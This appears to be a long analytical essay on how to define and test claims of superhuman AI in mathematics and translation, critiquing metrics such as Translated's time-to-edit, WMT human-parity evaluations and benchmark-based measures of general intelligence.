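The second question arose with Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics. This Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense and that it predicts no massless particles. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part and asked five physicists to check it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

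Peter Woit of Columbia University still rejects the claim. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description of the prize problem, which excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote that description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee that approved the proof. Witten calls it a "very important milestone" in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Woit's objection would apply even if the proof had no errors, because he and OpenAI disagree about what counts as solving the first part. A criterion should settle that kind of dispute before the test.

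### Choosing a target for mathematics

An exam is the easiest target to test. It gives a success rate that testers can compare with people's, and they can repeat it with each new model. But a strong enough system will score at or near the maximum, so an exam is a good way to test whether a system is better than any one mathematician but a poor way to test whether it is far better.

A target that counts accepted proofs will never run out of statements to prove, but most true statements interest no one, and a system could prove thousands of easy ones. Somebody has to judge their importance. In the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, 30 expert referees reviewed 39 AI solutions to ten problems without knowing who had written them. They considered novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. This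 kind of review catches faults that Lean can't detect, but referees have to repeat the work for every new system.

A fixed list of open mathematical problems gives a success rate, can include problems that nobody can yet solve, and lets experts judge the importance of each problem before the test. The proof assistant Lean then checks the proofs. The list becomes less useful over time because later models may train on published solutions, so testers have to drop those problems or add new ones.

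The list also needs a human comparison, which *FrontierMath Erdős* lacks. One option is the rate at which mathematicians settled similar problems before AI could help, which would compare a system with the whole field rather than with the best individual. If mathematicians settled one in fifty each year (an invented figure), they would settle about 1.4 of the 68 in a year. A criterion for superintelligence could require one system to settle ten times as many, or about 14, within a year and a stated budget. Finding the true rate would take some historical research.

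By this standard, the evidence is strongest in mathematics. AI systems have settled problems that specialists had tried to solve for decades, and no one has shown anything similar for diagnosis or programming. It is still unclear whether one system can do this across most of mathematics, since 51 of the 68 problems were unsolved at the end of October. The table compares the most relevant target or test in each field.

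| Part of the criterion | Diagnosis (Nori and colleagues) | Programming (superhuman coder) | Mathematics (*FrontierMath Erdős*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and tasks | 304 difficult published cases, with no healthy patients | Any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, with no fixed test | 68 open conjectures, chosen by one mathematician |
| Human comparison | 21 generalists, the best of whom scored 41% | The best engineer at an AI company | None measured, though specialists had not solved the problems |
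| Test conditions | Physicians have no outside sources, and the system uses its own harness | Unstated; METR's separate tests normally count cheating as failure | One attempt, $300, 72 hours, no internet and no human help |
| Margin | None set; the measured lead was 39 points at the low-cost setting | 30 times the speed, with parity in quality | None set |
| Beyond the score | Cost of visits and tests, reported but not required | Reasonable cost and, in a later version, 30 times as many agents as engineers | A proof that Lean accepts |
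| Strongest claim the evidence supports | Superhuman accuracy on these cases, compared with generalists who have no references | None about the full target, which METR's tests don't measure | One system can settle a few important open problems without human help |

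## Translation: setting and judging a superhuman target

No program can verify a translation the way a proof assistant verifies a proof, so every target for translation depends on how people respond to the text. They can be timed as they correct it, choose between it and another version, or mark its errors. People have used all three methods to claim that machines translate as well as human translators. The strength of each claim depends on who the judges were, what they saw and which human translation they compared with the machine's.

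### Timing the corrections

Translated, a translation company based in Rome, measures how long its freelancers take to correct machine output. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* calls the measure Time to Edit (TTE):

TTE = time spent checking and correcting a segment / words in the original segment

A translator who spends 30 seconds on a 12-word sentence has a TTE of 2.5 seconds per word. The times come from Matecat, an editing program in which a machine suggests a translation of each sentence and the translator corrects it. By 2022 the company had recorded more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers.

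The Next Web (2023) reported that the average time to edit machine translations fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds. Translated's target is 1 second, which it gives as the time a top professional needs to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes. In December 2022, Translated (2022) announced that machines would reach this target "within the next several years" if progress continued. The company calls this point the "singularity", which MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022) explains as the moment when AI equals human intelligence, a much bigger claim than equal editing times.

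The forecast comes from extending a straight line:

- yearly fall = (3.5 − 2.0) / 7 = about 0.21 seconds
- time left = (2.0 − 1.0) / 0.21 = about 4.7 years

TTE would reach 1 second in 2027, counting from the end of 2022. The Next Web gave "around five years", and MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gave about six. Rounding alone could explain the difference. The line would reach 1 second at the end of 2028 if the true averages were 3.4 and 2.1 seconds, and in 2026 if they were 3.6 and 1.9.

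The trend in time to edit (TTE) can't stay linear, because it would reach zero in 2032 and people need time to read. Translated says the trend up to 2022 was surprisingly linear, but the two published averages fit a flattening curve equally well. Between 2015 and 2022, the gap between TTE and 1 second shrank by 60%, from 2.5 seconds to 1.0. If the gap keeps shrinking by 60% every seven years, TTE will be 1.4 seconds at the end of 2029 and will never reach 1.

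It is unclear whether the trend held after 2022. OKDIARIO (2026) still gave "closer to 2 seconds" as the current figure in March 2026, but its article repeats the old announcement and reports no new measurement. If the linear trend had continued, TTE would have been about 1.3 seconds by then, so a new measurement of 2 seconds would have refuted the forecast.

### Why one second would not show superiority

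All of these figures come from Translated, which sells machine-assisted translation and has an interest in the result. Its translators also changed systems over the years, from Google's statistical system to Google's neural one and then, from 2018, mostly to Translated's own ModernMT. ModernMT adapts to translators' corrections, so some of the improvement may come from their earlier work. The editing program changed too, but Translated considers this effect small because the time people spend on perfect translations has stayed stable. It adds that the quality of the finished work hasn't changed significantly. These checks are sensible, but neither rules out a shift towards easier texts.

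The sample covers only jobs into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, for which machines have plenty of training text. Translated also dropped every sentence that took the translator more than 10 seconds per word, since the translator may have been interrupted or the sentence may have been unusually hard, and this removes some of the machine's worst failures.

A stranger choice was to drop every sentence that the translator left unchanged. Suppose a machine gets 40 of 100 equally long sentences right, and the translator spends 1 second per word reading those and 2.7 seconds per word correcting the other 60. The average is about 2.0 seconds over all the sentences and 2.7 over the edited ones. If the machine improves and gets 80 right, the overall average falls to 1.3, but the average for edited sentences stays at 2.7. Dropping the unchanged sentences can therefore hide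 real progress. It is also hard to see how the average for edited sentences could reach 1 second per word, because that is the time it takes to read a sentence and change nothing.

TTE also reflects only the errors that translators notice. If a machine drops the word "not" from a contract and the translator overlooks it, the sentence takes no extra time to edit. In Translated's own error counts, machine output had about 50 errors per thousand words. A top translator's corrections brought this down to about 10, and a second professional's review brought it down to 5, so even the top translator left about five errors per thousand words that another professional could find.

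Even without these problems, TTE couldn't establish a superhuman result. A translation better than any professional's still takes about a second per word to read, so a good translation and a brilliant one can both score no better than 1 second per word. Reaching the target would show parity with professionals at most. TTE is more useful for the company's own purpose of finding out whether a new machine saves its translators time.

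### The dispute over human parity

Researchers usually compare machine and human translations directly. Human parity means that judges rate machine output as no worse than human output under a stated protocol. In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100, and the machine's average score did not differ significantly from that of professional translations.

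If researchers report parity whenever they find no statistically significant difference between human and machine translations, a weaker test makes parity easier to report. Careless raters or a small sample make a real difference less likely to reach significance. To show that a machine is no worse than people, researchers should first state how large a deficit would matter, then show that the true deficit is smaller.

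Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison the same year with professional translators, who chose between Microsoft's translations and human ones. When these raters judged accuracy from single sentences, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, not a significant difference. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. They found the human versions more fluent in both cases. A rater who sees only one sentence can't notice, for example, that a machine has called the same phone app by two different names in neighbouring sentences.

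Antonio Toral and colleagues checked the origin of the Chinese sentences, about half of which had been translated from English articles. Translated prose tends to be simpler and to keep some of the structure of the source language, so translating it back into English is easier than translating text originally written in Chinese. On the originally Chinese text, they found evidence against parity. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from the machine's.

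*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) confirmed that professionals can tell human translations from machine translations. It used ten systems per language pair from the 2020 contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The contest's ratings came from crowd workers for Chinese to English, and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. Those ratings agreed poorly with the ratings of professionals who marked individual errors, which also showed a wider gap between human and machine translations.

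The professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater marks each error, classifies it (as a mistranslation or a grammatical slip, for example) and calls it minor or major. The usual weights deduct 1 point for most minor errors and 5 for most major ones, so a passage with four minor and two major errors typically loses 14 points. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper version, in which the rater marks minor and major errors and then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100. Both schemes make it harder to give a fluent mistranslation a high score, because the rater has to look for errors first.

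Counting errors is also biased, since a dull translation of a joke may contain no mistakes. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) finds that ESA and MQM both lean towards accuracy, and in its data machines now surpass the human reference on accuracy. Rankings changed with the protocol and the quality that raters judged, so the paper is cautious about any claim that one system is best. Accuracy should dominate when judging translated instructions for taking a medicine, but a criterion for novels also needs readers who compare the two versions as prose.

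### Machines against human references in 2025

The 2025 WMT contest adopted most of the lessons of this dispute. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings for 16 language pairs, 15 of which included a professional human translation (the reference). The texts were originally written in the source language, and raters saw each passage within its document. The organisers also picked news, speech and social media texts that a model had predicted would be hard to machine-translate, which puts the machines at a disadvantage.

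The table gives the scores of the reference and the best machine. Scores are ESA points out of 100, except in the last two rows, which give MQM penalty points (lower is better).

| Language pair | Human reference | Best machine | Machine's lead | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 12.9 | Paid crowd |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 7.9 | University annotators |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 6.3 | Professionals |
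| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 5.5 | Paid crowd |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 4.2 | University annotators |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 3.0 | Paid crowd |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 2.8 | University annotators |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2.3 | Paid crowd |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.2 | Paid crowd |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 | Paid crowd |
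| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 | Professionals |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 | Professionals |
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 | Professionals |
| English–Korean | 1.9 lost | 2.5 lost | −0.6 | Professionals |
| Japanese–Chinese | 3.5 lost | 4.4 lost | −0.9 | Professionals |

At least one machine was significantly better than the reference in nine pairs, and the reference was significantly better than every machine in five others. In Korean, the reference and the two best machines did not differ significantly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine in 12 of the 15 pairs.

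The last column suggests that the argument about raters is still unsettled. The reference finished first or tied for first in five of the six pairs rated by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the nine rated by others. The languages, translation agencies and competing machines also differed between these pairs, so the raters may not be the cause. A tester could check this cheaply by having professionals rerate the Russian and Serbian translations.

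Some of the ratings are also less reliable than their precision suggests. One annotator rated all the Czech–German translations, and another is listed as the only annotator for English–Czech. The English–Ukrainian raters spent 0.3 seconds per source word, roughly enough to read either the source or the translation once, while Translated allows one second per word to check even a perfect translation. On passages that everyone in a language pair rated, the correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese.

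The references came from professional agencies, and a different partner paid for each language pair, so their quality varied. Kocmi and colleagues note that such translations can contain errors and don't necessarily get the revision that a published novel or a sworn translation gets. Human raters gave the Russian reference 70.5, and two AI judges gave it their lowest score for any reference. Gemini's 12.9-point lead in Russian may therefore be due as much to a weak reference as to a strong machine translation. But the AI judges' scores can't settle this alone, because they also ranked the Icelandic reference second-lowest, while experienced Icelandic translators put it almost ten points ahead of every machine.

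The best check is for Serbian, where a machine translation researcher with experience as a translator rerated nine versions of 40 documents. The researcher also marked "rewards", passages that departed from the original wording but kept the meaning and sounded completely natural. The official raters had missed some non-existent words and had marked some correct passages as errors. Gemini still did clearly better than the human translation on both errors and overall score. Rewarded passages made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and roughly 3.5% in Gemini's. A mid-ranked system had the highest share, 5.7%, but also made many grammatical mistakes, so idiomatic writing and correctness don't always go together.

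Scores varied widely by text type. Speech was the hardest, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts with mistakes in them, although they could also use the original audio. In English–Russian, the best entry averaged 77.0 on speech and 94.8 on fiction. The fiction score is less impressive than it looks, because the English material was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers hadn't selected for difficulty. Raters who look for errors may also give full marks to a translation that loses the author's voice.

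In the languages with the least training data, the results range from excellent to useless. Gemini beat the human reference in both Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, and Maasai, but it scored 94.9 out of 100 in Bhojpuri and 9.8 in Maasai. Kocmi and colleagues describe the Maasai translations as largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. Because the Maasai reference scored 9.6, beating it doesn't show that Gemini translates Maasai well. That score means that either the reference or the rating failed too, and the four raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.17.

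Translation into Egyptian Arabic shows why automatic scores can't replace human raters. A system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model came first in the automatic ranking for this language pair, as it did for nearly every other. Human raters gave it 3.2 points out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0. Systems tended to produce standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, a mistake that automatic measures easily miss. The Hunyuan system had also been trained on measures similar to those used in the ranking, so it had learned to score well on them.

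### What changed in 2026

In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that people would evaluate every system in the next contest, using a new protocol that contrasts translations. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the resulting data contain 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems. Raters classed 49% of the errors as major, so the translations still had many serious errors to correct.

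But the references became less suitable for judging a superhuman claim. WMT (2026) describes them as either machine output that people had edited or machine translations that software had selected and reviewed (pseudo-references). A machine that beats a pseudo-reference has only beaten other machines, while an edited machine translation measures what people and machines achieve together.

Edited machine translations seem to be strong. *FACET*, an AI judge entered in the contest's evaluation task, ranked them first or second in every language pair where they appeared, with an average rank of 1.3. Human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3, according to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026). Editing may produce better translations, or the judge may score text higher because it started as machine output. The paper leaves that question to human raters.

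People judged a similar comparison in *LocQE* (2026), which uses one company's data from adapting texts for foreign markets. They preferred the version that a human had edited last 61% of the time and the raw machine translation 14% of the time. This suggests that professionals could still improve the company's machine output, but it doesn't show whether they would do better than the machine if they translated from scratch.

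AI judges give newer models high scores, but the scores are hard to interpret. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, averages the scores of two AI judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That same model is also the top-scoring translator, with 94.1. With a different judge, it scores 82.7 and drops to fourth place, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The two judges disagree most on less widely supported languages, where a test depends on them most. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol 94.1 and 91.2 for translation between Chinese and 32 other widely supported languages, but 92.1 and 71.8 for translation between Mandarin and five languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. A company could cite the first judge to claim near-perfect Tibetan, even though the second judge's score would indicate serious problems. *Hy-MT3* compares machines only with one another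 on these tests, so neither score shows how well a human Tibetan translator would do.

### A full criterion

The requirements below correct the faults described above. The numbers are only a proposal.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Languages | Twenty translation directions, named in advance. At least eight involve a language with little training text, and half of those go into that language. |
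| Texts | For each direction, 100 whole documents written in the source language after the system's training ended: 20 each of news, contracts, medical leaflets, fiction and recorded speech. |
| Human comparison | A professional who specialises in the type of text translates each document, and a second one revises it. They have normal deadlines and pay, and may use dictionaries but no machine translation. |
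| Test conditions | The system receives the same documents and instructions as the translators. It runs in one fixed version, makes one attempt and has no human help. |
| Raters | Three professional translators per document, all native speakers of the target language. They see the original and both complete translations in random order, without knowing who or what produced them. |
| Score | Penalty points per thousand source words: 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for one that could cause serious harm, such as a wrong dose. |
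| Margin | At most half the penalty points of the revised human translation, with 95% confidence. |
| Minimum per language | The system meets the margin in every direction. The human translation must itself score below 20 penalty points, or the result for that direction doesn't count. |
| Beyond the score | No more potentially harmful errors than the human translations. For fiction, readers of the target language also prefer the machine's version at least half the time. |

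Each rater judges both versions so that differences in strictness largely cancel out. When ten annotators scored the same translations for *Hy-MT3*, their scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100.

Suppose the revised human translations have seven minor errors and one major error per thousand words, or 12 points. The system may have at most half that, 6 points, because a claim of superintelligence requires a demanding margin. If it scores 5 and the gap to the limit has a standard error of 0.8 points, it fails, because the 1-point gap is less than two standard errors (1.6 points). With the same standard error, a score of 4 passes.

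A system that produces unusable Maasai fails because of the minimum per language, however well it does in the other 19 directions. The developer could then drop Maasai from the claim, which would be honest as long as the new claim named the 19 directions. The limit on the human score deals with references so poor that beating them proves nothing.

Current systems meet the practical conditions. In the 2025 contest, GPT-4.1 translated 97% of documents in one piece with their paragraphs intact and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, while one small model did so for only 27%. The best systems also beat ordinary professional reference translations in most of the language pairs tested.

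ESA scores aren't penalty counts, so the margin of half the errors is approximated here as half the reference's distance from 100. The nearest misses were in English–Serbian and Czech–German. In English–Serbian the reference scored 88.7, so a machine needed about 94.4, and Gemini scored 94.2. In Czech–German Gemini needed 91.4 and scored 90.7. In Russian it led the reference by almost 13 points, but it needed 85.3 and scored 83.4. No machine met the margin in any of the 15 pairs, even with no allowance for statistical error and with references that a second professional had not necessarily revised.

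The systems of late 2026 are probably better than those tested in 2025, and some may now meet the margin in Serbian or German. Icelandic would take a far larger improvement, since a machine would need 93.8 points and the best one scored 77.6. It is still unknown whether any system meets the requirements for contracts, medical leaflets and potentially harmful errors, because the 2025 test included no contracts or medical leaflets and its two grades of error did not separate harmful errors from the rest.

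The best-supported claim so far is much narrower than the criterion. In translating general texts from English into Serbian, a machine's output had fewer errors than a professional translation from an agency, and a second evaluation gave the same result. This makes the machine superhuman on that measure, compared with that translation. A company that wants to claim more could start by paying a second translator to revise the Serbian reference, then running the comparison again.

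## Whether success at one task shows general intelligence

By calling its target for editing times the "singularity", Translated treats success at translation as a sign of intelligence in general. Such an inference can rest on any of three claims:

- Necessity: no system could do the task well without general intelligence.
- Sufficiency: success at the task is enough evidence to conclude that a system has general intelligence.
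- Prediction: systems that score higher on the task also tend to score higher on other tasks.

The necessity claim is the strongest. If it holds for translation, any machine that translates well must have general intelligence, so a single narrow system that translates well is enough to refute it. The sufficiency claim can still hold if such exceptions are rare. The prediction claim only compares systems with one another, so it can hold even if none of them is generally intelligent.

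### Whether translation needs general intelligence

The best-known argument that a single task can require general intelligence comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In 1960 he imagined a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for a small child, and many languages have different words for the two. Grammar doesn't help a translator choose, but readers choose the enclosure because they know a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that machines could not translate to a professional standard without human help, because they would need an encyclopaedia's worth of facts and the ability to draw conclusions from them. He thought it fanciful that anyone could build such a machine.

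His example shows that translating some sentences correctly takes knowledge the text doesn't contain. But a program could know the sizes of boxes and pens and still be unable to plan a journey or learn a new game. It might even translate the sentence correctly without knowing the sizes, because "pen" usually means the enclosure in texts about toys and small boys. A tester can check for this by changing the story. If John has just taken his pen apart, and the box is from a doll's house and as small as a grain of rice, "pen" probably means the writing tool, although the text still mentions a boy and a toy.

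Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would require making a machine as intelligent as a person, and they often give translation as an example. The name imitates "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. Mathematicians have proved that every problem in a large class called NP can be converted into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has shown how to convert other intellectual tasks into translation. For example, translating a question about a patient's symptoms from English into Italian does not answer it.

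The correct translation of a sentence can depend on almost any fact. Suppose a text mentions a theorem and a hypothesis, says that only one of them is true, and continues, "It is true because…" The French word for "theorem" is masculine and the word for "hypothesis" is feminine, so translating "it" with a pronoun requires knowing which is true. A professional would ask the author or reword the sentence, and a machine can match the professional by doing the same. It is therefore more plausible that general intelligence is necessary for translating every possible text perfectly than for meeting the targets people set in practice.

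Dedicated translation systems are the best evidence that practical targets can be met without general intelligence. Microsoft built its 2018 system only to translate Chinese news into English, and claimed that it matched human translators. That claim didn't hold up when professionals judged whole articles, so the system shows that useful translation doesn't require general intelligence, but not whether superhuman translation does.

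General-purpose models now do very well at translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's breadth may have helped it in the 2025 WMT contest, but its developer may also have spent more on it. A fairer test would train two systems at the same cost, one on translation alone and one on many kinds of tasks, and compare their translations.

### Chess and translation as signs of intelligence

People once made similar claims about chess. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be a general intelligence and not just a chess player. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess.

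Success at a task is strong evidence of general intelligence only if narrow systems rarely succeed at it. Suppose we give a new system a 10% chance of being generally intelligent before the test, and generally intelligent systems pass 90% of the time. If narrow systems pass 1% of the time, a pass raises the chance to 91%. If they pass 30% of the time, a pass raises it to only 25%. In 1979 it was reasonable to think that narrow programs would almost never reach the top in chess. Now that ordinary chess engines beat every human, winning at chess is almost no evidence of general intelligence.

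The company Translated says many AI researchers believe that solving translation is the closest thing to producing AGI, but it doesn't name any of them. It calls natural language the most complex problem in AI and says translation depends on an accurate model of reality more than any other narrow task does. Marco Trombetti, the head of the company, said in a 2022 talk that translation is hard for machines because language is "the most natural thing for humans".

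Translation is a better test of general intelligence than chess, because a text can be about anything, while chess requires knowledge only of the game. But Translated's own data weaken the argument, because the fall in editing times came from engines built only for translation. If those engines had cut editing time to one second per word, the company would have announced the singularity even though the software couldn't answer the questions it translated.

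Translated's explanation of the trend gives more support for prediction. The company suggests that each step towards perfect translation takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that growth in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency has met this need. The same resources improve machines at many other tasks, so translation scores might rise along with other scores even if translation doesn't require the other abilities.

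### A common factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed a single underlying ability, general intelligence or *g*. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

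Several researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models, comparing models across benchmarks instead of people across tests. They look for a single quantity that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. If that quantity accounts for nearly all the variation, one number per model is almost enough to reconstruct its score on every benchmark.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used 19 well-known models with complete scores on five benchmarks. Krakauer also reports the 66% figure shown in the table for Ilić and Gignac's study. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises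 a smaller 2023 study by Burnell and others.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66% of the variance, plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component with 90% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | A general factor |
| Burnell and others, 2023 | 29 | The HELM collection | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |

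The 2023 study is less of an exception than it looks, because its three factors were correlated. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with the language modelling (predicting text) factor and at 0.51 with the reasoning factor.

Scores on different benchmarks rise together partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time and repeated the analysis. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so models that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

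A common factor doesn't have to be a single ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a common factor also appears in people's test scores if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. Language models also train on much of the same text, and larger models tend to score higher. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* finds that size explains about a quarter of the differences in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data. Ilić and Gignac write of general "ability", not "intelligence", because the scores may mostly reflect what models have learned rather than how well they handle something new. Several of their tests also come from one large exam, MMLU, and tests with the same format are likely to correlate more.

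Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. The first principal component of scores on four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share fell to 80% for seven models from the next six months and 64% for four later ones. He accepts that the samples are too small to confirm the change. With only four models, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

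He also removed the general component from the five-benchmark data and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the average would be close to −0.25 anyway, because each model's scores above and below its general level roughly cancel out, so it isn't evidence of specialisation. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Models that did better than expected on hard mathematics tended to do better than expected on graduate-level science too (a correlation of +0.59), but those that did better than expected on school arithmetic tended to do worse than expected on science (−0.80).

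Even a very strong common factor only measures how models compare with one another. Three models that score 10%, 20% and 30% on every test have perfectly correlated scores, but all fail most of the questions. Haznitrama and colleagues found serious gaps despite the common factor. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for reopening an empty box. Eleven people averaged 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. Several models also had a record of their moves but scored close to zero on the harder version when it was presented as pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text contained no new information. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

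### Why training on the task can break the correlation

Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, tested whether translation quality predicts performance on other tasks. They gave 14 general language models translation tasks and nine other benchmarks in many languages. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, translation quality as scored by the best automatic measure had a median correlation of 0.91 with the other benchmark scores.

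However, this correlation compares languages within one model. Phi-4 answers questions better in the languages it translates into better, as one would expect if it had been trained on a lot of French and very little Yoruba. The correlation doesn't show that models that translate better also reason better.

The choice of tests may also have raised the correlations. One reading test takes its passages from the same collection that the researchers used to measure translation. Two other benchmarks use machine-translated questions, which are probably worse in languages that are hard for machines, and this would lower any model's score. The correlation was weaker for mathematics, with a median of 0.72, and some correlations were calculated from as few as three languages.

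Suppose a better study compared hundreds of general models and found a correlation of 0.9 between translation and the average of all other tasks. A model two standard deviations above the mean at translation would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on the other tasks, and would rarely differ from that figure by more than 0.9. Now suppose a developer takes an average model and trains it only on translated texts until it also scores two standard deviations above the mean at translation. The correlation still predicts 1.8 for the other tasks, but the true figure is 0, or less if the training has damaged other abilities.

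The prediction fails because the correlation describes models trained on broadly similar mixtures of text, and the specialist was not trained on such a mixture. Similarly, a child's score on a vocabulary test is a good sign of how much the child has read, unless the child has memorised the words in the test.

A milder version of this problem affects general models. Krakauer points out that AI companies optimise their models for known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that human intelligence testing doesn't have. If a regulator made translation the official test of general intelligence, companies would have a strong reason to train for translation, and the correlation that justified the choice would weaken. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

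### Scoring every possible task

The obvious alternative is to test many tasks. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the broadest possible version, which covers every task that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is a task, and V is the system's expected reward on that task, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. The sum runs over all tasks, and the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simpler tasks count for more.

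No task can add more than its weight to the total, because V can't exceed 1. A task with a ten-bit description adds at most 1/1,024 to a total that can't exceed 1. A full description of translation would have to cover two languages and a way of judging the results. If that took a million bits, perfect translation would add at most 2^(−1,000,000), so a system that translated perfectly and failed at everything else would score almost zero.

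Under the formula, success at translation can't show general intelligence, but translation also adds almost nothing to the score of a system that can do everything else. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the tasks. A language with a one-bit command for "translation" would give translation half the total weight. As with Chollet's measure, nobody can calculate the score exactly.

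Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, therefore use the Legg–Hutter score to think about what happens as a test covers more and more tasks, rather than taking it literally. They suggest that one could limit it to tasks of current or future human interest. They also discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score but that no computer could run. A more specialised algorithm may still beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, so even in theory the best system at one task doesn't have to be the most generally intelligent.

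### Ten abilities instead of one

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. Its list of ten abilities is short enough to test and comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

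| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

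*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quotes GPT-5's total as 58%, probably from an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*. The ten scores in that paper's third version add up to 57%. In August 2026 its official page gave totals of 27% and 57% and listed no later model, so these totals are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks that anyone can assess by hand, so an outsider could score a newer model, though two assessors might disagree on some tasks.

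Translation isn't one of the ten abilities. A flawless translator could earn up to 10% for reading and writing, and perhaps some credit for general knowledge. It would earn nothing more for translating far better than any human, because each ability is capped at 10%. The cap suits a definition of human-level AI, but it means the total score can't identify a superintelligence.

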